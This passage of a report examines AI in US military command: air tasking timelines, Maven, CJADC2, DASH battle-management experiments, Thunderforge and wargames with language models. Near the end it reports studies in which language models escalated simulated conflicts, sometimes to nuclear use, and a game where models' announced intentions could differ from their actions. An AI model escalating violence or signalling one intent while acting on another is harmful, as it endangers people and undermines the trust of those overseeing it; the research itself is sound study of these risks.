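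It is less clear how much of an air war can run this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the capacity as "quite limited" because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for such tasks. But Lingel and colleagues cite Air Force figures showing that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79% of the points aircraft aimed at were on targets planned outside the cycle.

The two accounts probably describe different things. An order can schedule an aircraft, its fuel and its bombs without naming a target, and the crew then waits in the air until somebody finds one. If commanders send up many aircraft this way, dynamic targeting can account for most of the bombing. This works well when advancing troops keep meeting enemy vehicles. It is less suited to Franks's request, because dozens of fixed targets may each need particular weapons and support. His request came too late for the plan and included more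 targets than the alert aircraft could handle.

Aircraft that wait for targets use more tanker fuel, and Lingel and colleagues judge their missions less efficient and riskier than those with a full plan. In 2020 a small staff coordinated dynamic strikes. Almost half of the combat operations division dealt with defence against enemy aircraft and missiles, and the rest coordinated the strikes largely by hand, talking to one another and searching separate databases.

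Lingel and colleagues expect future wars to depend more on dynamic planning and less on deliberate planning. They point out that the United States would probably be on the defensive at the start of a war with China or Russia. A 72-hour cycle would be too slow if the attacker could achieve its aims in 60 hours.

### What software could take over

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to save the most time in target development, allocation and order production. They leave out the guidance stage, which they consider mainly strategic.

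Staffs currently develop targets in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Secrecy rules and poor connections often prevent them from working on one shared copy, so they edit separate copies and then have to reconcile them. This is slow and dangerous. If a site moves from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's file may still send an aircraft there. A single system with current data on every target would remove much of the copying and some of that risk.

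To estimate the time saved, the CSET paper cites the Maven Smart System, which it says greatly sped up the Army's targeting. But Maven's best-known result is the 20-person cell, which supports the paper's claim that an air operations center would need fewer people. It is weaker evidence for a particular reduction in hours.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make their strongest case for allocation, which they compare to parcel delivery, with bases as warehouses, aircraft as vans and targets as addresses. Delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx already use algorithms to schedule huge numbers of deliveries and to rearrange them when an urgent parcel arrives. An air planning system could produce a schedule in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the step might take a few hours with human review and corrections, instead of the present 12 to 18. The same software could calculate the consequences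 of a late change and offer planners several ways to make it, which would have helped Franks even if the cycle had still taken 72 hours.

Scheduling air missions is harder than scheduling delivery vans. A strike aircraft may need an escort, a jamming aircraft and a tanker to arrive at the right moments, and an enemy may try to shoot it down. The problem is still suitable for computers, but these complications also make errors more serious, so planners would have reason to check the result more carefully than a parcel company does.

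Producing the order would become "close to a push-button operation", since most of the work is entering details from the master plan into rigid formats. Software could also prepare a version for each ally, leaving out information that ally is not allowed to see.

According to the CSET paper, AI probably can't do weaponeering reliably, so experienced people should keep doing it, along with the detailed planning of each mission. Today, flying units promise the center a set number of flights each day with a general-purpose load of weapons. If a target needs something unusual, planners have to contact the unit to find out whether it can provide it. Software could save phone calls by showing both sides what is available, but people would still decide how to attack.

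The report also lists risks. Planners may trust a recommendation too readily, or assume that the software has already cross-checked the information. Commanders who see fast results may leave the staff too little time for the judgements it still has to make.

### Data held by squadrons

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the software would be fairly easy to build because companies already run comparable systems. They say the main obstacle is access to the military's own data.

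In one example, a target requires four long-range JASSM-ER missiles. The software finds a squadron with two F-35 fighters that can carry two each, and two pilots who are free to fly. But only the squadron has a record of whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, so someone has to ask. There are similar gaps in the data on weapons stocks, fuel and the condition of individual aircraft. Much of this information is in local spreadsheets, and squadrons often treat it as administrative.

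The people who keep these records are reluctant to share them because outsiders may misread the data or find mistakes in it. The CSET paper takes these concerns seriously but recommends that the record-keepers help design the system rather than withhold the data. It expresses hope that a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which ordered the services to open their data to AI, will overcome resistance. The history in the paper gives reason to doubt this. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing in 2006, and several directives followed. The services now share intelligence and the locations of their units much faster, but have made little progress in sharing data on stocks, repairs and qualifications.

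Lingel and colleagues found a similar problem inside the air operations centers. The standard system had more than 40 applications. The two installed at the most desks were a chat program and a set of office products. Staff did much of their planning in these two, although neither could exchange data with the other applications.

### From TBMCS to KRADOS

The Air Force still produces its air tasking orders with the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), which Lockheed Martin developed in the late 1990s. The system reached the air operations center for the Middle East in 2000–2001. TBMCS turns a finished master plan into the order and its supporting documents, but it does not manage the whole cycle.

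In 2017 the Air Force cancelled AOC 10.2, an attempt to modernize its air operations centers, after the project ran into security weaknesses and trouble connecting outside applications. Kessel Run, an in-house software team that releases small applications quickly and improves them with users' help, took over the work. By 2020, according to Lingel and colleagues, Kessel Run had digitized only a small fraction of the centers' work. Its applications did not store the data that machine learning would need, and they ran only on "secret" networks, although some space and cyber operations require higher classifications.

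Research projects had trouble reaching the centers. The Air Force Research Laboratory published work in 2013 on the Intelligent Pairing Assistant, which matches requests for intelligence to the aircraft and sensors that could collect it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded planning tools under a program called RSPACE, but in 2020 the centers could not use them unless Kessel Run rewrote them for its own platform. Lingel and colleagues concluded that, after decades of research by the laboratory and DARPA, few command technologies had reached the centers and none of those used AI.

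Kessel Run's main product for this work is KRADOS, a cloud-based suite that the Air Force intends to replace TBMCS. The center for the Middle East first used it in operations in 2021. As of July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that selected centers have KRADOS and that it works with live data there. They do not believe this is true of the other new tools they identified, including AOC-Anywhere, which Pacific Air Forces ordered in 2024 to connect experimental applications with live data. They found no system that uses AI to manage the whole cycle, though they acknowledge that secrecy limits what they can see. They also leave open whether a future system should replace TBMCS or work alongside it. Nine years after the cancellation of AOC 10.2, KRADOS has not fully replaced the 1990s software.

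### How much time faster software would save

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a process becomes faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run on several processors at once. If *p* is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then the whole process becomes *S* times faster:

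*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Software could affect the stages of the air tasking cycle from target development to order production. These run from 60 hours before execution to 12 hours before, which is 48 of the 72 hours, so *p* is 2/3. If software makes these stages ten times faster, they take 4.8 hours. With the other 24 hours unchanged, the whole cycle takes 28.8 hours, which is 2.5 times faster.

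| Change to the 48 hours | Length of cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 48 hours | 1.5 times |
| Ten times as fast | 28.8 hours | 2.5 times |
| Instant | 24 hours | 3 times |
| Ten times as fast, except for 12 hours of weaponeering | 39.6 hours | 1.8 times |

Even with instant software, the cycle would take 24 hours, with 12 for guidance and 12 for the flying units. The final row assumes that people still do the weaponeering at their present pace and that it takes 12 of the other 48 hours. This would add almost 11 hours to the tenfold result. The 12 hours are an assumption because the official timetable does not separate weaponeering from allocation.

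Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would accelerate steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but they get 60 by adding the lengths of the stages, which counts the 12-hour overlap twice. With *p* at 60/72, speeding up those steps tenfold would appear to cut the cycle to 18 hours, which is less than guidance and unit preparation alone take.

A cycle of 28.8 hours would still be a large improvement. In the war that Lingel and colleagues imagine, the attacker needs 60 hours, so the defender could begin flying a completely new plan with 31 hours left. Under the present 72-hour cycle, that plan would come 12 hours too late.

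The center works to a daily schedule of meetings, but the calculation assumes that nobody has to wait between steps. If software completes a target list at 2 a.m. and the commander approves lists at noon, ten hours of the time saved are lost. To avoid that delay, the headquarters would have to change its meetings as well as its software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly write that faster processes rarely bring much improvement unless decision roles and human oversight change too.

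Human review could also limit how fast the cycle runs. If one person spent a minute on each of 300 targets, the review alone would take five hours, which is more than the 4.8 hours available in the tenfold case for everything between guidance and the finished order.

The 24 hours that the software doesn't affect could also change. Some long-range bombers already take off using a draft, before the center publishes their order. If other units began preparing from drafts, more of the work would overlap and the cycle could fall below 24 hours. But late changes could lengthen preparation, for example if ground crews had to replace one type of bomb with another. The timetable records deadlines, which may differ from the hours people work. If staff now finish some steps early and wait, using software to speed up those steps will save less time than the formula predicts.

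A headquarters could also keep the official 72-hour cycle and use the hours saved within it. It might move the deadline for targets closer to execution or spend more time comparing plans. Either choice could improve the air campaign.

### Looser orders

Another way to shorten the cycle is to decide less at the center. Under mission command, the center issues mission-type orders, which give a unit an aim and let it choose the means. For example, the center might give a wing two tankers and order it to keep the air defences around a port out of action until noon, rather than assign it forty targets with weapons and times.

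The U.S. Air Force's 2024 manual already lists mission-type orders among the products of an air operations center, and the service's targeting doctrine calls for people at all levels to act on the commander's intent when they lose contact with headquarters. Faster planning would not help a squadron that never received the plan, and lost contact is a serious possibility. In 2020, Lingel and colleagues reported that the centers in Hawaii and Germany, which would direct air operations against China and Russia, were in unprotected buildings above ground. They also feared that attacks on satellites and cables would prevent plans made in Hawaii from reaching bases in Guam, Japan and the Philippines.

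Looser orders would also partly avoid the data problem. A squadron knows which of its pilots can fire a JASSM-ER, so the center would not have to collect that record before anyone could plan the mission. In terms of Amdahl's law, the center would drop some steps rather than speed them up. But the cycle would get shorter only if wings could do that work quickly, and a wing has far fewer planners and intelligence analysts than the center. Software might be most useful for helping these small staffs plan their share of the campaign.

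The main drawback is that units compete for the same support. If four wings plan separately, all four may want the same tanker at dawn, or two may attack the same radar while nobody attacks the one beside it. *JP 3-30* reflects this problem by calling for very explicit orders when aircraft from different bases or services fly a mission together, and allowing less detail when a single base or service can do the job alone. Large attacks on well-defended targets usually need explicit orders, so they would gain least from looser orders and most from better scheduling at the center. A wing that patrols one area with its own aircraft could work from a short statement of the aim, which would leave the center with fewer missions to schedule.

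## Joint all-domain command and control and the pursuit of decision advantage

A wing that plans its own missions still depends on tankers, intelligence and targets that other units control, some of them in other services. Since 2019 the Pentagon has tried to make sharing between services routine through joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), which is meant to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all services so that each can act on what another has found. In a hypothetical case from Stars and Stripes (2025), a Navy ship or an Air Force jet detects a target and passes on the data for rapid analysis, and ground forces then strike.

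The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes JADC2 in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) as a way to use data in making and communicating decisions, and "not itself a system". At present, a "swivel chair" analyst reads data on one system and types it into another. Ending this manual transfer means changing many systems that different services own, agreeing on data formats and getting permission to share data. The capability can therefore exist in part. For example, two services might share target positions but keep separate records of fuel and ammunition.

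CSIS quotes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as saying the effort will give commanders sensors and systems "across the tactical, operational, and strategic levels". The office is explicitly claiming that one set of connections will help at all three.

### From service programmes to a network with allies

Each service began with its own programme. The Army had Project Convergence, and the Navy has Project Overmatch, which *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* (Host, 2026) describes as its contribution to the joint effort. The Air Force's part is the Advanced Battle Management System, a secure network for sharing data from the field, according to GAO's *Battle Management* (2023). GAO found that at that time the Pentagon had not yet decided which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or what it still had to develop.

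In 2023 officials added a "C" for "combined" to JADC2, making it CJADC2. *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) reports that, according to Margie Palmieri, a senior official in the digital office, they wanted to signal that US forces always fight alongside allies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) lists sharing information with partners as one of five lines of effort in the strategy's implementation plan.

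Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 in February 2024. Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that it grew out of a series of experiments led by the Pentagon's digital office. Fourteen months later, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 or track its progress. The services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation, and few people knew what others had learned from experiments. GAO expected this approach to deliver the capability much more slowly, "if at all". The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly with the third, but GAO still lists all three as open.

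Without agreed measures, nobody can say how far beyond "minimum viable" the network has come, or whether it has sped up any decision that involves more than one military service. GAO also found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing data. The officials it interviewed did not know of anyone working on the problem, and the leaders of CJADC2 said it was not their responsibility. Software can at least shorten the paperwork for sharing data with foreign partners. CSIS describes a Maven feature that tracks the disclosure rules, processes requests and sends out whatever the rules allow.

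### The argument for deciding first

Decision advantage is the ability to understand, decide and act faster or better than an opponent. The case for it extends Boyd's OODA loop. Every action changes the situation, so a side that acts before its opponent has finished deciding makes that decision outdated. If one headquarters completes a cycle in two hours and its opponent needs six, the first has acted three times by the time the second responds to what it saw at the start. The slower side must either carry out a plan for a situation that no longer exists or start again, and it falls further behind each time.

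Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, extends the argument in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* by treating the range of choices open to each side as something to fight over. AI that filters information, ranks options and speeds up commitment can steer an opponent onto predictable paths and close off other responses. Annett adds that it can "compress opportunities for political intervention", without specifying whose politicians lose the opportunity. If they include a government's own politicians, the speed that unsettles the enemy also leaves that government less time to stop its forces.

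Supporters can also point to China. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Beijing is pursuing its own version of the network, or a countermeasure to it, called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. A US headquarters that kept its present pace might therefore become slower than its Chinese counterpart.

The theory assumes that the fast decisions are sound. Suppose that in six hours a slow staff makes one decision, with a 90% chance of getting it right, while a fast staff makes three, with a 60% chance of getting each right. The fast staff has about a 22% chance of getting all three right. But it can also notice and correct mistakes sooner, which may be worth more than getting the first decision right. This helps only when a mistake can be undone, so it would help a staff that sent a patrol down the wrong road but not one that fired a missile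 at the wrong building.

Forces also have to carry out the decision in time. For example, two brigades might be racing for a mountain pass, which the first will reach in 12 hours. The second needs six hours to plan and ten to march. If software cuts its planning to one hour, the second brigade will arrive first, in 11 hours. But if its march takes 14 hours, it will lose even with instant planning.

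Supplies impose a similar limit over a longer period. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital chief, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, then asked whether supply chains could support such a conflict for months or years. The strikes averaged about 340 targets a day, and quicker targeting also uses up weapons sooner.

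Finally, faster decisions give an advantage only if the opponent depends on keeping pace. A commander who has hidden launchers, laid mines and given crews their orders in advance doesn't need to answer every move, and may only need to outlast the other side's patience or ammunition. An opponent can also attack the equipment that the faster side relies on for its speed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that Iran aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

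These conditions are easiest to meet when both sides must respond within minutes and already have weapons in place, as in air combat or missile defence. They are harder to meet over a campaign. Most experiments provide little evidence about the theory, because they time one side's decisions and don't measure how those decisions affect an opponent.

### 6,000 solutions in an hour

The Air Force has published unusually detailed results from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas that began in 2025. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes the second, DASH 2. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software for a single function, choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The developers first watched battle management crews do the work unaided.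 The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software on speed, number of options and quality.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. Collins (2026) notes in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the systems ranked their recommendations, so nobody had to read them all. But an officer who reads only the top three for a problem is relying on the system's ranking to rule out nearly 300 others.

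Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the human teams. In one case 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 unusable options. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said the software might, for example, pair a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He expected people to have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

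DASH 3, in September 2025, set a broader task. American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce courses of action, which are sequences of steps that carry out a commander's aim. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled ship. The DASH 2 figures below come from Claude, and those for DASH 3 from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

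| Experiment | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of options valid | Under 1 minute, 97% valid for the best tool |

Claude's times imply that the software was 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, put the gain at 16 times, according to Collins. The published accounts don't make clear whether the lower figure includes the time people spent checking the options. If it does, it would be the better guide to how much sooner a crew could act.

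The conditions in DASH 3 favoured the software, so the gap in quality is less decisive than it looks. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives Ohlund's own caveats. Organizers deliberately took people outside their normal training, gave them about 20 pages to absorb, and put them under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained. The company behind the 97% result had also reorganized the briefing material so that its tool could read it. The comparison sets the best result among several tools (97%) against the human teams in general (48%). Weather played a part only when staff announced its effects by hand.

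The experiment is still good evidence that software can draft a plan from unfamiliar data faster than a tired crew, and sometimes better. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, called some of the results "80% solutions" and a good starting point. But Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can execute. If all 13 steps took equally long, completing this one instantly would save less than 8% of the total time.

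Most of the problems were tactical, although moving aircraft between bases can affect a whole campaign. The Air Force has since tried combining functions. According to Executive Gov, Ohlund said early results from a two-week experiment in May 2026 showed significantly faster decisions, though analysis was still under way. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes another sprint in July with the Space Force.

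### The Maven memorandum

On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has formal approval and its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memorandum, which calls AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2. Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up the whole effort, including an assessment of whether one manager should run it "with clear accountability for results".

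A single manager would answer GAO's complaint that nobody was dealing with problems that cut across organizations, but would not by itself provide the missing measures of progress. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the appointment was a good idea, but warned that making Maven the only platform for command could tie the military to Palantir for a decade. Emelia Probasco, who had studied the 20-person targeting cell, thought the new status would push the services to organize training and maintenance. But Probasco feared it might also stifle Maven, which had grown quickly because it had little formal structure. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), another former official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

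The Pentagon planned to spend $103 million on the relevant program in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), then asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. It plans to request over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. CSIS puts the 2027 request at $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which gives different services and allies a shared picture of targets. Officials wrote that the increase would replace "fragmented deployments" with tools for the whole joint force, conceding much of GAO's criticism. The Army requested $3.7 billion for its own command networks, according to Munoz in *Pentagon budget 2027*.

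In June the Pentagon launched another project, Agent Network, to develop AI for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). In August DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Colonel Molly Solsbury, who had taken part in Scarlet Dragon Oasis, was Maven's new director. Officials had also suggested creating an office to combine Maven with another data system in a new platform for CJADC2.

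### What each level has received

The tactical level has received the most new systems. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and that every US regional command uses it. The Army has also begun giving its new command network to a corps, after more than a year of trials in two divisions (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

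At the operational level, Stanley told Congress that Central Command had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. This is the strongest official claim of faster work above the level of individual strikes, but it still concerns targeting, and it is hard to assess because Stanley did not define when the measured period began or ended. European Command has turned Maven into a shared command system to replace its older picture of operations. Indo-Pacific Command is working on a tool for supply decisions, which might affect the pace of a campaign more than further gains in targeting would.

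Stanley spoke more frankly about the imbalance in September. Harper quotes Stanley as saying of tactical uses, "We're really good at that." The Pentagon was not good at connecting supply data, from manufacturers to units, well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. Those preparations belong to the operational and strategic levels, and they depend on factories and contracts as well as data.

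Strategic leaders have mainly gained a better view of operations. Stanley described Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the forward operator to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. The testimony includes no figure for any time saved in presidential decisions.

### Senior leaders on the same screen

The generals Singer describes chose bombs and directed small units because drone video let them see the fight. A shared network tempts senior officers to intervene in the same way on every target on the map, and hundreds of people can use the same data at once. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is by law an adviser who commands no forces, but a question from someone so senior can still make a unit wait.

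A few interventions by senior officers can cancel a large gain in speed. Suppose a network cuts a unit's average decision time from 20 minutes to two. If senior officers then review one decision in ten, and each review takes three hours, the average rises by 18 minutes, back to 20. Nine decisions in ten still take two minutes, so an official could truthfully report a tenfold improvement in the typical case. But the reviewed decisions would probably be the most important ones, since those draw senior officers' attention.

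How often such interventions happen now is unknown, because Stanley gave no count of them and Singer's cases predate Maven. Some of the delay may be useful, because a government may want to review any attack that could widen the war.

Annett's version of decision advantage emphasizes speed that leaves less room for political intervention, but the network gives political leaders more opportunities to intervene. Annett proposes shifting human authority during a conflict, so that people approve each action when the risk of escalation is high and only supervise when events move too fast. Somebody would have to decide when to shift, and in a crisis the risk of escalation and the pace of events may rise together. Commanders could instead decide beforehand which targets need senior approval and leave the rest to the unit. That would protect the unit's speed only if senior officers did not intervene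 in the decisions left to it, even when they could watch events live.

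## AI in campaign planning and in decisions to use force

Most of the work in a large headquarters is planning, though some senior officers spend time watching individual strikes on a shared screen. Commanders need staffs because no one person can absorb everything a plan depends on. Each staff section follows one part, such as the enemy or supplies, and keeps an up-to-date assessment of it called a running estimate. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, call this estimate the basic unit of staff work.

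### How a staff plans a campaign

Western armed forces follow roughly the same sequence:

1. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher commander wants, which forces are available and what limits apply.
2. The staff develops several courses of action.
3. Officers play each one through against the enemy's likely responses, which they call wargaming.
4. They compare the results, and the commander chooses.
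5. The staff turns that choice into orders.

In a hypothetical campaign to reopen a strait, mission analysis might establish that the fleet has fuel for 60 days. One course of action is to clear the mines first, and another is to start by seizing an island. Wargaming might show that the island landing would reopen the strait a month sooner but lead to more deaths.

Language models currently help most with reading and drafting. Richards and Arrington report that in August 2026 the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform, partly for planning and logistics documents. AI agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network scan intelligence and turn what they find into options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, software drafted courses of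 action in under a minute, but these were for battle management rather than campaign planning.

AI is less advanced in wargaming than in other parts of planning. Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command software has no built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations. Corbett's project at the US Army Cyber Institute would add one for tactical units. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) found that researchers had done little work on how AI could support the whole planning cycle.

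Richards and Arrington conclude that a headquarters could shrink the part that produces information while keeping most of the people who coordinate and answer for it. They warn that a smaller staff may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief, and they want the Pentagon to test the idea in one headquarters first.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a US attempt to speed up planning for whole theatres of war. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to use it first. DefenseScoop (2025) listed the intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment.

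The argument for the project is that planning is slow because staffs spend so long on data. The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that collating and analysing the data for an operation's logistics can take hundreds of hours on the Pentagon's dated computers. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026), Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, gave the example of sending a ship to fire a missile. Planners must first check whether the ship has enough fuel to get there, where it will refuel and reload, and whether the launcher works. The answers affect one another, and the command wants AI agents to handle large numbers of these checks.

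*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (Defense One, 2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise against a simulated enemy. By October 2026 both commands were using it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of publicity for a Scale AI e-book. The summary also reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results at least as good. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" but doesn't name the organization, describe the task or give the number of teams.

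In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which advertises the e-book, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. That is a much larger claim than a 36% cut in mission analysis, which is only the first step of planning. If mission analysis takes 30% of the planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by about 11%, so a plan that took ten weeks to prepare would still take almost nine.

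AI may save more time in simulation. *Media Monitor* reports that AI agents can code a scenario in hours, a task that traditionally takes specialists weeks. *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Advances Readiness Through Strategic Industry Collaboration*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, makes a similar claim for a system that runs faster than real time. Colonel Craig Rumble, who heads the command's exercises branch, said such systems could build trust between planners and senior leaders. If they do, leaders could also approve plans sooner.

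Some parts of a campaign are much easier to simulate than others. A CSET report on decision support distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A program can calculate how long a fleet needs to sail 2,000 miles, but it has far less evidence for estimating whether the enemy will give up an island. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that in open-ended games run by language models, the models' text determines both what each side attempts and what happens as a result. A plan may therefore succeed only because the model wrote a plausible story. Matlin argues that such games should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

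Planning staffs can also lose their software. Indo-Pacific Command had introduced AI throughout its headquarters by early 2025. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using tools from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Stephenson said the command was already planning to become less dependent on any one model and was now "going faster". A headquarters that had cut staff because of the software would find it harder to adjust to losing it.

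### Two games at the US Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two games from July 2025 in which Army officers used Donovan, a Scale AI product. In the first game described, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

That game, held on 18 July during a course for theatre army staff officers, concerned the US Army's Pacific command. Because of earlier experiments, organizers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset. When they allowed it, still in an early phase, the players immediately asked Donovan for solutions. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this after thirty minutes, but one deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change the plan and nearly lost the game.

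Wilcox and Metcalf identify two errors of judgement. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees, and automation bias means trusting a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own reasoning.

On 1 July, students on the Army's basic course for strategists wrote US policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But they left out Taiwan, which did not appear in the scenario, their own papers or Donovan's responses. The lead facilitator noticed the omission, having seen other students miss Taiwan since it became less prominent in the news.

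Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and don't say how many people played or whether the software saved any time. Donovan gave the first team an early draft, but the time the team lost defending it may have cancelled any gain.

They also argue that command requires abductive reasoning, which here means making inferences about a situation without precedent, and that generative AI is incapable of it by design. The two games only weakly support that claim. The students missed Taiwan too, and the person who noticed had more experience than they did. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then, and later models may be better at spotting missing resources or countries. The anchoring deserves more weight because it was a human error. Better software might even make it more common, since people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

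Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the software, and stop using it if they no longer understand the plan. Following these rules would use up some of the time the software saves.

Military education may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 236 West Point cadets identified a target with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than similar people in a sample of 702 members of the public in nine countries. But identifying a target has a correct answer, so the finding may not extend to campaign plans, which may look reasonable for months before anyone discovers that they were wrong.

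### How software could influence a choice to go to war

Even if leaders don't delegate the decision to go to war, AI models could influence it by shaping the assessments and options they receive. The same could happen with decisions to use nuclear weapons, although seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

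AI can influence a decision to use force by warning of an attack, but most of its warnings could be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose that a neighbouring country prepares an attack in one month out of every 100. A program gives a warning in 95% of those months and a false warning in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 months, it would give 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so the chance that any one warning is correct is only about 16%. A minister who hears that the program is "95% accurate" could easily think the chance is 95%. In practice, nobody would know the error rates this well, because wars are rare and there are few cases to test the program on.

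Early warnings can also slow decisions down in a useful way. If software detects a mobilization two weeks sooner, a cabinet has two more weeks to ask questions, consult allies and talk to the other side.

If an intelligence service, a defence ministry and an ally all consult the same model, a cabinet may mistake one forecast for three independent ones. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this problem algorithmic monoculture in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss.

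Ranked lists of options can influence leaders by leaving some out. Jensen and colleagues gave language models fixed choices in nuclear scenarios, then added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions. The models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 about other nuclear questions. When they did, they mostly suggested combining the listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A cabinet that saw only the original list would have to think of these alternatives itself.

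When software lists the options, it may also leave out delay. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow events so that "cooler heads" can prevail. Software that ranks options by how soon they produce a military result would put waiting near the bottom.

### Language models in nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes early experiments in which all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Researchers have since tested newer models in more detailed simulated crises.

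In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each side then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

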